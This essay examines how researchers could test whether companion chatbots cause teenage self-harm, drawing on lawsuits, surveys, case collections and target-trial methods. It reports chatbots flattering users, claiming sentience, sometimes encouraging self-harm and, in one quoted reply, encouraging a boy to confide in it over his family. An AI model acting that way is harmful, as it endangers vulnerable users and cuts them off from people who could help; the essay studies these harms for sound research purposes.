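# How to Test Whether Companion Chatbots Cause Self-Harm: Lessons from Research on Television and Violent Games

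## The deaths, the rival explanations and the earlier dispute over media violence

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose. On Character.AI, for example, users talk with invented characters that can play a friend or a lover. OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some users also confide in it. Since 2024, American families have sued the makers of both products, alleging that the conversations led their children to self-harm (deliberately injuring oneself, with or without intent to die) or suicide.

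OpenAI and some researchers point to another possibility, that people already at risk are the ones who turn to chatbots. Either explanation would produce more self-harm among users than among non-users, so counting cases cannot show which is correct. Researchers who studied violent television, and later violent video games, faced the same problem for sixty years without reaching agreement.

### Who uses companion chatbots

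The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses "AI companions" to mean chatbots designed to engage people emotionally, often in an intimate role. Some of these products have tens of millions of active users. People also become attached to ordinary assistants without meaning to, while using them for work. That is a good reason to define a companion chatbot by how people use it, because a definition based on the maker's intentions would exclude ChatGPT and therefore one of the two best-known deaths.

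The number of people who count as users depends heavily on how the question is worded. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, but only 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Only 3% used Character.AI. Younger adults were more likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support, with 1 in 5 of those under 30 saying they did so in the same survey (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

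The figures for teenagers vary even more. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of 13-to-17-year-olds surveyed in autumn 2025 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) gives 19.2% for ages 12 to 21, up from 13.1% a year earlier, but RAND asked a broader question than Pew, about advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed". The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students, but only in schools enrolled in its own programmes, so the sample was not national. Nearly three in five had used AI when sad, stressed or lonely, and a little over one in ten talked to it for companionship. The highest figure is in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or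 companion* (2026), which reports that 77% of teenagers have used AI in their free time and 47% do so at least weekly, but does not separate companionship from other uses.

A researcher who counts every teenager with a ChatGPT account as exposed is studying a different population from one who counts only teenagers looking for company. Of the young people who took mental health advice from a chatbot, 63% told RAND that nobody else knew, so parents and doctors often cannot reliably report who was exposed or when. RAND estimates that about 8.2 million young people seek such advice. In a group that large, some would die by suicide in any given year even if chatbots had no effect.

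### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had begun using Character.AI in April 2023, and his mental health severely declined soon after, according to the suit described in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google in October 2024. Tech Justice Law, a group representing the parents, alleges that when he spoke of suicidal thoughts, the app's safeguards failed to respond and the chatbot repeatedly returned to the subject. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* offers a contrary reading of the published messages, in which the chatbot pleads with him not to consider suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, as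 reported in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, before any trial on whether the chatbot caused his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents say that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him to take his life. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* summarises the allegation. OpenAI said on its website that it had trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help, but conceded there had been moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". In its November 2025 court answer, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Other families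 have since brought similar claims against OpenAI, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) follows some of them.

Both disputes depend on whether the boy's problems began before or after he started using a chatbot. Garcia says that a boy's health declined after he started, and OpenAI says that the boy in the other case was already in danger.

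### Three explanations of one association

The survey evidence leaves the same uncertainty. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI for emotional support, advice on problems or companionship, or when in distress, had poorer mental health on average, and more of them had a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. That history may include suicide attempts made before a student first used a chatbot, which the chatbot cannot have caused. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, says in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether students already in distress are more likely to turn to AI.

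There are three explanations to consider:

1. The chatbot causes self-harm, including in people who would otherwise have been safe.
2. People at risk choose the chatbot, which makes no difference to what happens to them.
3. The chatbot worsens the state of people who were already at risk.

The third is also a causal claim, but only about a susceptible subgroup, people on whom the exposure has a larger effect than on others. It contradicts only the last part of the second. A lonely boy may well go to a chatbot because he is lonely, and then see even less of his friends because the chatbot is always there. People at risk would then be both choosing the chatbot and suffering from it. OpenAI's statement about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, if accurate, is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not create the risk from nothing, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT made the risk worse.

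To say that a chatbot caused an injury is to compare what happened with the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. If a girl used a chatbot all winter and hurt herself in March, the counterfactual is what would have happened to her over those same months if she had not used it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it, usually from other people who did not use a chatbot.

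The stand-in is misleading if users already differed from non-users before they started using the chatbot. *Self-selection* means that people at higher risk choose the exposure, as when teenagers on a waiting list for therapy sign up for a companion app in the meantime. It can arise through *reverse causation*, where the supposed outcome leads to the exposure, as when a student opens the chatbot at night because of suicidal thoughts. It can also arise through *confounding*, where a third factor influences both and creates a misleading association. Bullying, for example, may drive a child to a chatbot for company and, separately, to self-harm.

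*Correlation* and *relative risk* both measure how strong an association is. A correlation, written r, ranges from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If the teenagers who chat longest also tend to report the most distress, r is above 0. Media-violence researchers mostly use this measure. Relative risk, the usual measure in medicine, is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. If 4 in 1,000 users and 2 in 1,000 non-users attempt suicide in a year, the relative risk is 2.

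A hypothetical population shows how much self-selection alone can change these numbers. Of 10,000 teenagers, 1,000 are at high risk, with a 10% chance of self-harm in a year, and 9,000 are at low risk, with a 1% chance. Half of the high-risk teenagers (500) use a companion chatbot, compared with about 6% of the low-risk teenagers (also 500). In the first column, the chatbot has no effect. In the second, it raises the risk of its high-risk users from 10% to 15% and does not affect anyone else.

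| | No effect | Worsens the state of high-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm among 1,000 users | 55 (5.5%) | 80 (8.0%) |
| Self-harm among 9,000 non-users | 135 (1.5%) | 135 (1.5%) |
| Relative risk | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Correlation (r) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Cases the chatbot caused | 0 | 25 |

Users of a harmless chatbot thus have a relative risk of 3.7. In the second column, people at risk choose the chatbot and it also harms them. A researcher who assumed that users would otherwise have harmed themselves at the non-users' rate would expect 15 cases among 1,000 users. There were 80, so the researcher would attribute 65 to the chatbot, which caused only 25. Even a chatbot that reduced self-harm could look dangerous. If it cut the risk of its high-risk users from 10% to 8%, users would still harm themselves at three times the rate of non-users. The table also shows that the same facts can sound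 alarming as a relative risk of 3.7 and trivial as a correlation of 0.09.

There is fairly good evidence that people at risk choose chatbots. RAND found that young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely to ask a chatbot for mental health advice, though that could partly reflect a general readiness to seek help. People also use chatbots for reasons other than distress. In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing.

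There is less evidence that chatbots then make matters worse. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest struggling children seek out AI, which may in turn worsen their difficulties. Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern about people with existing vulnerabilities, who may both use AI more heavily and be more easily harmed by it. They describe mixed results for companion chatbots: some studies associate heavy use with more loneliness, others find that chatbots relieve loneliness, and one line of work finds no measurable effect on social health.

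Their overall judgement, published in February 2026, was that there is "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue". They also noted that systematic studies are lacking. Companies' defenders can fairly quote the overall judgement, but the existing studies have small samples and short follow-ups, so they could easily miss a real effect on something as rare as suicide.

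### The dispute over media violence

Parents blamed entertainment for suicides long before they blamed chatbots. Freethink lists American suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song, a Judas Priest record, the online game *EverQuest* and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, and says such suits generally failed, partly because the plaintiffs could not show causation. But the research that made the most progress on causation was about violence towards others.

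The US Senate took up concerns about violent television in the 1950s, and in 1972 a scientific committee reported on the subject to the Surgeon General. From the 1990s attention shifted to video games. The psychologists Craig Anderson, Brad Bushman and Rowell Huesmann became the best-known advocates of the view that violent media make people more aggressive, both immediately after exposure and years later. Jonathan Freedman, a psychologist in Toronto, reviewed the television studies and disagreed. He accepted that children who watched more violence were somewhat more aggressive, but denied that anyone had shown that watching it was the cause. Christopher Ferguson made a similar argument about games. In *Twenty-Five Years of Research on Violence in Digital Games and Aggression* (2014), he and Malte Elson called the evidence on harm "at best, mixed" and accused colleagues of overstating it.

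The tone got worse with time. In 2010 one journal printed two comments on the same paper by Anderson and colleagues: "Nailing the coffin shut on doubts that violent video games stimulate aggression", by Huesmann, and "Much ado about nothing", by Ferguson and a co-author.

Some researchers took a position between the camps. In 2003 Michael Slater and colleagues proposed a "downward spiral", in which aggressive adolescents seek out violent media and the media reinforce their aggression. The third explanation of the chatbot findings is the same idea, but it is harder to test with chatbots. A television programme was the same for every child who watched it, whereas a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types, so the user's state of mind affects what the chatbot says as well as the decision to use it.

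## What individual deaths and chat logs can show

Some users of any popular product will die by suicide, whether or not the product affects them. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The global suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), an international suicide-prevention association's summary of World Health Organization (WHO) estimates. At that rate, about 107,000 of OpenAI's users would die by suicide in a year, or roughly 2,050 a week, even if the product had no effect on anyone. All of them would be recent users, and many would leave behind conversations that their families could find.

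This estimate assumes that users resemble the world's population in age, sex, country and mental health, that the rate has not changed since 2021, that the number of users stays the same all year, and that OpenAI counted people rather than accounts. None of these assumptions is exactly true. Small children rarely use ChatGPT and hardly ever die by suicide, so the rate among users is probably somewhat higher than the world average, and if chatbots attract people in distress, it is higher still. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the user base has become more global and diverse, which makes the world average a better guess than it once was.

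The figure of 8.9 is also age-standardised, or adjusted to a fixed mix of ages. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports 727,000 suicides in 2021. Dividing that by a world population of about 7.9 billion gives 9.2 per 100,000, or some 110,000 deaths a year among users. Corrections of this size don't affect the argument, because even if users died at half the average rate, there would be about a thousand deaths a week.

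Counting deaths also can't show that chatbots are safe. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 1,070 more people would die each year, but researchers could not detect that increase, or a decrease of the same size, by counting deaths. The debate over violent games had the same problem. After school shootings, commentators pointed out that the killer had played violent games, but so had a great many boys his age who never hurt anyone.

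### How many users talk about suicide

The families who sue point to long conversations about suicide, which are far less common than chatbot use in general. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure in August, so it is probably the latest share that OpenAI has published. NPR applied it to 900 million users and arrived at 1.35 million people a week. With 1.2 billion users, it would be 1.8 million if the share has stayed the same.

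OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms for its detection system to find enough of the real cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide. The system detects 54 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. It would then flag 154 users, or about 0.15%, and nearly two-thirds of those would be false alarms. The system could also miss people who only hint at their plans. OpenAI has since worked on recognising patterns of harmful intent across separate conversations. It said in 2025 that future measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, so a rise in the published share would not necessarily mean that more users were suicidal.

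Conversations about suicide are much more common than suicides. Even if every one of the 2,050 people who die in a week had told ChatGPT of their plans, only about 1 in 880 of the 1.8 million would have died. Some deaths will also follow such conversations by coincidence. The number depends on the expected suicide rate among people who talk to a chatbot about suicide, which OpenAI's figures do not include. If that rate were 20 times the world average, about 60 of the 1.8 million would die each week even if the chatbot contributed to none of the deaths, which is enough to supply many news reports.

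### Three collections of cases

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for terms such as "ChatGPT suicide" and "AI chatbot psychosis", screened the first 100 results of each search, and kept articles in English or French that described a specific case. This left 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, on 36 cases. Among 900 million weekly users, one would expect about 27,000 suicides in four months even if the product were harmless. The 36 cases are a tiny fraction of that number, and journalists did not choose them at random.

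Chung and colleagues report suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 entries with complete information, but there were more entries than cases, so a death that several newspapers covered appears to count several times. Fatal outcomes made up 19 of 21 entries on minors and 17 of 35 on adults. This difference may reflect news coverage rather than greater danger to minors, because an editor may be more likely to report a child's death than an adult's, and is unlikely to hear of a child who recovers. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the 71 articles and Character.AI in 10, but ChatGPT also has far more users. Only 1 of 61 entries relied on police or medical documents, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots. The reviewers did not try to verify any of the cases, and they state that media reports cannot establish causality.

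Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had much better material for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 users. The team, based mostly at Stanford University, recruited people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They found them through an online survey, the Human Line Project (a support group for people harmed by AI) and, in a few cases, referrals from journalists. The researchers wrote 28 codes for the messages, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot describing itself as sentient, and used a language model to apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's agreement with human readers was only moderate, but about as good as the readers' agreement with each other (0.57 against 0.61 on scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

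More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. In 21.2%, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The researchers verified 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots often acknowledged the user's feelings in reply, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm.

That last finding shows that the behaviour the families allege does happen. But the team left out logs without evidence of delusions, so the study cannot show how often chatbot use leads to delusions, let alone to self-harm. It also had no logs from unharmed users, and a chatbot that flatters everyone would produce the same 80% in theirs. The direction of influence is also unclear. Conversations ran longer where users declared romantic interest, but Moore and colleagues say such messages could either promote heavy use or result from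 it.

The largest collection of reports comes from a form on the Human Line Project's website, which people filled in between August 2025 and February 2026. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 185 usable reports, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, suicidal thoughts in 11 and death by suicide in four. Only 13 reports concerned anyone under 18, so the collection adds little evidence about teenagers.

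Everyone who filled in the form already believed a chatbot had done harm. The version for relatives included the question "What is the type of harm caused?", with hospitalisation, arrest, deaths and other harms to tick. A father who thought a chatbot had helped his daughter would have no reason to fill it in. The relatives' version also had no question about earlier diagnoses. Relatives and others mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis in 8.9% of their reports, while users mentioned one in 54.7% of theirs. The difference may exist only because relatives were not asked, but information about earlier diagnoses is needed to tell harm from self-selection. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and say they are not evidence of causality.

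The three collections are also not independent of each other. The Human Line Project supplied people to both the log study and the survey, and some of the 19 users had appeared in well-known press stories, so the same person could be in all three. Searches of patient records don't rely on people to come forward, but they find a case only if a doctor mentioned the chatbot in the record.

### How drug regulators judge a case

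Drug regulators regularly receive reports like these, in which a patient took a medicine and then fell ill. They treat a cluster of reports as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate, and they have methods for judging how strongly a single case implicates the drug. Occasionally a few cases are nearly enough to show that a drug caused the harm. Thalidomide caused limb defects that were otherwise so rare that doctors noticed when several babies had them. Suicide is far too common for a few cases to stand out in this way, so an assessor has to look at the details of each one.

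The Naranjo scale, a well-known questionnaire from 1981, uses ten questions to assess whether a drug caused a harm. Each answer can add up to two points or subtract one. A total of 1 to 4 makes the drug a "possible" cause, 5 to 8 a "probable" one and 9 or more a "definite" one. Although the scale was designed for drugs, it shows which facts matter when the suspected cause is a chatbot. The table applies it to two imaginary users, a man and a woman. The man talked to a chatbot more and more as his state worsened, and then died by suicide. The woman began to injure herself after some months of use, stopped when she gave up the chatbot, and started again when she returned to it. Both had other troubles that might explain what happened.

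| Question | The man who died | The woman who stopped and returned |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm come after the exposure began? | +2 | +2 |
| Did it get worse as exposure grew? | +1 | 0 (unknown) |
| Did it ease when exposure stopped? | 0 (unknown) | +1 |
| Did it return when exposure resumed? | 0 (unknown) | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it? | -1 | -1 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | +1 | +1 |
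| Total | 3 (possible) | 5 (probable) |

The other four questions, on matters such as the level of the drug in the blood, score zero for both. The man's death, though more serious, is weaker evidence of causation because he cannot stop using the chatbot and get better. We can therefore learn more about causation from non-fatal self-harm than from the deaths that reach the courts. The score in the first row also depends on what counts as the harm. OpenAI says that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT. If so, the score would be minus one if the harm is his suicidal thoughts, but still plus two if it is his death.

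The effects of stopping are harder to interpret with a chatbot than with a pill. A patient stops taking a medicine because a doctor says so, but the woman in the table may have given up the chatbot because she already felt better and gone back to it because she felt worse. That would be reverse causation, yet she would score the same three points. She may also have stopped because she had started therapy that week, and suicidal feelings come and go by themselves. An assessor would want to know why she stopped, what else changed, and whether the pattern repeated. It would be unethical to ask her to start again as a test.

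Collecting this information would take little effort. The US Food and Drug Administration's form for reporting drug reactions includes questions about whether the problem eased when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether it came back when the patient resumed. The Human Line Project's form for relatives includes neither question. Morrin and colleagues could report that 8 people had recovered and that 30 still had symptoms, but not whether those who recovered had first stopped using the chatbot.

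### Unpredictable deaths and word-for-word records

Some sceptics think that no amount of detail would justify blaming a chatbot for a particular death. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that a lawsuit blaming a chatbot for a suicide relies on an understanding of suicide that psychiatrists do not have. It quotes a *New York Times* article on Igor Galynker, a psychiatrist who lost three patients to suicide, none of whom had told him they meant to harm themselves. One literature review found that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before. The sceptics argue that if a doctor who sees a patient regularly cannot tell that she is in danger, nobody can be confident that she would have lived without the chatbot.

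This is a good argument against certainty about one person, but something can cause harm even if we can't predict whom it will harm. Doctors cannot say which smoker will get lung cancer, even though smoking causes it. If suicide is so hard to predict, OpenAI also cannot be confident that a boy with earlier suicidal thoughts would have died anyway. Techdirt accepts that some conversations could make things worse for a person already in crisis, which is the claim about a susceptible subgroup.

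People may also tell a chatbot what they hide from a doctor. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Her therapist, her parents and her best friend did not know that she was suicidal. Months later the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT. Her mother gave them to NPR, and the family has not sued. A clinician interviewing her would have recorded no suicidal intent, but the log shows that she had told ChatGPT about it.

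A chat log contains the exposure itself, word for word and in order. Television researchers never had such a record. They usually had to ask children or parents which programmes the child watched, then guess how much attention the child had paid. PolitiFact quotes a reply from court records in Adam Raine's case, in which ChatGPT told Raine that his brother had met only the side of him that Raine chose to show, while it had "seen it all" and was still his friend. The message, sent seven months before Raine's death, establishes what the chatbot wrote and when. It also suggests a mechanism, in which a lonely person comes to trust the chatbot over the people who could help.

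A log cannot show what a user would have done without the chatbot. Rottenberg's mother believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people, but the 1,800 pages of logs cannot show whether her daughter would otherwise have told her therapist, or anyone at all. They do show that the chatbot recommended a crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. Logs also leave out most of a person's life, including quarrels, illnesses, drinking and conversations on other apps, unless the user mentioned them.

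People can disagree even about whether a reply was good. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, in conversations about suicide and other mental health problems, agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. Ordinary readers who know that the user died will probably judge the answers more harshly, and lawyers for the family and the company will each choose the passages that help their case. People have already interpreted the published messages in the Setzer case in opposite ways.

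A fairer assessment would start from every suicide in a given area and period, rather than only those that reached a newspaper or a support group, and would seek permission to read the complete logs of everyone who had used a chatbot. Raters would read these logs mixed with those of living users who had been equally distressed when they began, cut off at a comparable point. They would apply written criteria without knowing which users had died. If the chatbots had encouraged hopelessness or secrecy more often in the conversations of those who died, that would be much stronger evidence than any number of transcripts from the dead alone. Even then, the people who died might have written darker messages and so drawn darker replies.

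## Writing down the causal claim to be tested

"Chatbots cause teen suicide" is too vague to test. It could mean that particular replies have led a few teenagers to their deaths, or that fewer teenagers would die each year if companion chatbots did not exist. These are different claims, because chatbots could have led some teenagers to their deaths while keeping a larger number alive.

Epidemiologists have a method for making such claims precise. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) advises researchers, before they analyse any data, to describe the randomised experiment that would answer their question if it were ethical and practical. Hernán and Robins call this experiment the *target trial*.

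### The target trial

Hernán and Robins use the example of hormone therapy and breast cancer. The eligible women are within five years of menopause, have never had cancer and have not used hormone therapy in the past two years. They are assigned by lottery either to start taking oestrogen plus progestin and stay on it unless certain illnesses develop, or to take no hormones. Follow-up starts on the day of the lottery and lasts five years, or until a woman develops breast cancer, dies or drops out. The outcome is breast cancer diagnosed by an oncologist. Researchers also choose in advance whether to estimate the effect of being told to start the therapy, even if some women soon give it up, or the effect of staying on it. They write down how they will analyse the results and which differences between the women they will adjust for.

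They turn to existing records only after this, in the second of the two steps that Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data*. They look for women who met the criteria and compare those who happened to start the therapy with similar women who did not. The same approach works for everyday behaviour. *Physical activity across mid-life and mortality outcomes in Australian women* describes an imagined trial that assigns women aged 47 to 52 either to meet exercise recommendations for 15 years or not to meet them, then looks for both patterns in an existing study.

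Mistakes about when follow-up starts can hide real harm. Some studies of hormone therapy and heart disease compared women already taking hormones with women who had never taken them. The therapy raised the risk soon after women started, so the current users may have included few of the most susceptible women, who had already fallen ill. Hernán and Robins think this may help explain why the studies missed the early harm. A survey of teenagers who currently use Character.AI has the same weakness, because it leaves out anyone who has died and probably many who quit because the app made them feel worse.

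Defining heavy use by what people did later causes a related error. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with aspirin. If patients count as aspirin users only once they have filled three prescriptions, and that takes a year, every aspirin user has survived at least a year. Aspirin then looks protective even if it does nothing. Similarly, if a researcher defines heavy chatbot use as 100 days of use in a year, a boy who dies six weeks after he starts cannot reach 100 days and would be counted as a light user.

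A good protocol prevents these mistakes, but it doesn't remove self-selection, because researchers can adjust only for differences they have data on. Vart (2026) argues in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that even the word "emulation" is too strong, since observational data cannot reproduce random assignment.

### What counts as exposure

The simplest definition of exposure is any use of a chatbot, but this combines activities that may have opposite effects. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of young adults in which those who used AI for social and emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less. These are only associations, but a study of "any use" could average the two and find no link to mental health.

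Emotional use is a better definition, but it often has no clear beginning. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that it commonly begins during ordinary tasks, as when someone asks for help with a tense email and then complains about a colleague. About 3% of interactions on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. A boy might start using ChatGPT for homework in September and first tell it that he is lonely in January. If follow-up starts in September, it includes four months without emotional use. If it starts in January, researchers will treat his loneliness as something he brought to the chatbot, even if hours of chatting since September helped cause it.

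The product also changes while people are using it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as a conversation went on, while the October version was more stable. A girl who used ChatGPT throughout that autumn therefore had two different exposures, both called ChatGPT. Products also differ from each other. In tests with invented teenagers in crisis, companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika tended to do worse than general-purpose chatbots, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026).

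Researchers can avoid some of these problems by defining the exposure as one kind of reply. Kim (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two transcripts in which a chatbot responded to the same everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot wrote warmly in the first person and expressed commitment. In the other, it made clear that it was not human and gave only information. The comparison is precise, but the children read the conversations instead of having them. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that harm can build up over hundreds of messages, none of which looks dangerous alone. If they are right, a study of single replies would miss this harm.

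### Exposure to a product or to harmful content

A survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 shows why this distinction matters. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study cyberbullying, asked teenagers about their use of chatbots and 13 kinds of harmful experience. Florida Atlantic University summarises the results in *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. Nagata and colleagues report that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

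These figures measure exposure to harmful content. They do not show how many teenagers went on to harm themselves, or whether those who did would have done so anyway. Most users in these figures do not report such replies, so a study of all users could greatly dilute the replies' effect. Suppose that 2% of teenagers who do not use the product harm themselves in a year, that encouraging replies double this risk, that other replies do not change it, and that 15% of users receive encouraging replies. Then 2.3% of all users will harm themselves, a relative risk of only 1.15. A study of the encouraging replies themselves would find a relative risk of 2, but self-selection would still be a problem because the replies depend on what teenagers write.

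Published accounts also disagree on whom the percentages describe. Florida Atlantic University says in one place that 47.1% of users had at least one harmful experience, and in another that 47.1% of all the teenagers surveyed did. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, applies the figure to users. If the 14.7% who reported encouragement to self-harm are a share of everyone surveyed, they number about 510, or nearly a quarter of the teenagers who had ever used a chatbot. If they are a share of users only, they number about 310.

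Teenagers may also misremember. A teenager who answers yes may have received a message urging her to hurt herself, or she may be thinking of a character in a role-play or a clumsy reply to a question. If 5% of teenagers who never received such a message said they had, and everyone who did receive one remembered it, the true share would be about 10%. Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, and heterosexual teenagers more often than others. The researchers found this counterintuitive because earlier work had found that LGBTQ+ youth face more risk online. Boys' greater use of chatbots may explain part of the difference, but joking or careless answers could also contribute.

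Memory errors are especially damaging when they depend on the outcome. A girl who has hurt herself has a reason to search her memory for what the chatbot wrote, while a girl who hasn't may have forgotten the same message. The first girl would then report more exposure even if both had received identical replies. Chat logs avoid this problem, and so does passive sensing, in which software records what people do on their devices as they do it. Maheux (2026) has used passive sensing to study how young people engage with generative AI.

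### Compared with what?

A parent deciding whether to delete an app wants to know what would happen without a chatbot. A company or a regulator would often find it more useful to compare the chatbot with a safer one. Comparing it with a search engine would show whether conversation adds any danger beyond that of the information itself. Comparing it with a human helpline would help a school decide where to send a distressed pupil.

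Whether a chatbot causes or prevents self-harm can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose that, among 1,000 distressed teenagers, 40 would harm themselves with no help, 35 if they used an existing chatbot and 25 if they used a safer one. The existing chatbot prevents five cases compared with no help, but causes ten compared with the safer version.

For many teenagers, a realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. Four in ten teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services, according to McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*. Helplines are not a proven benchmark either. Zuromski and colleagues report that text-based crisis services staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but that there is too little evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

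The choice of comparison also affects how much self-selection distorts the result. Hernán and Robins warn that confounding may be especially serious when researchers compare a treatment with no treatment. Teenagers who type their troubles into a search engine probably resemble chatbot users more than untroubled classmates do, so search-engine users may be the fairer comparison group.

Even "no chatbot" can mean several things. A girl may never have started using one, may have quit by choice, or may have lost access overnight because the company barred minors. Hernán and colleagues recommend separate target trials for starting and for stopping, since the effects may differ. Hernán has also argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill-defined unless one says how people would lose weight, because exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference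 in epidemiology* objects that this demand for precision goes too far, since obesity could then no longer count as a cause. The objection is reasonable, because researchers could learn that a strong attachment to a chatbot is dangerous before anyone knows how best to end it. But a legislator who wants to ban chatbots for minors needs to know what the ban would do, and that requires a specific comparison.

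### What went wrong in research on games

Researchers used "violent game" for anything from cartoons to realistic shooters, and "aggression" for anything from hostile thoughts to behavior in laboratory tasks to assault, so the two camps often tested different claims. A finding that students have more hostile thoughts just after playing a shooter does not contradict a finding that boys who play such games commit no more assaults than boys who don't. Anderson and Ferguson could each have been right about some of what they measured while disagreeing about whether "violent games cause aggression".

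Research on screens repeated the mistake. In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of the vaguely defined effects of "screen time" on "mental health". An hour of screen time could be spent doing homework, talking with a friend or watching videos. They worry even more that researchers might now measure exposure to AI by asking young people how long they use it. "Harm" is already becoming as broad a term as "aggression" was. The 47.1% in Hinduja and Patchin's survey includes both teenagers whom a chatbot had asked for uncomfortable personal information and teenagers it had encouraged to harm themselves.

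### Two testable claims

"Chatbots cause teen suicide" can be rewritten as a claim about average users: among Americans aged 13 to 17 who have not used a chatbot for emotional support in the past six months, starting to do so every week raises the risk of a suicide attempt, fatal or not, over the next 12 months, compared with using chatbots only for other purposes. The claim about the susceptible subgroup is the same but covers only teenagers who had suicidal thoughts in the month before they started.

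One of these claims can be true and the other false. In the invented figures below, emotional use raises the risk of an attempt by a tenth among teenagers with recent suicidal thoughts and lowers it by a tenth among everyone else, perhaps by making them less lonely.

| | Teenagers | Attempts without emotional use | Attempts with emotional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent suicidal thoughts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
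| No recent suicidal thoughts | 90,000 | 900 | 810 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,900 | 1,910 |

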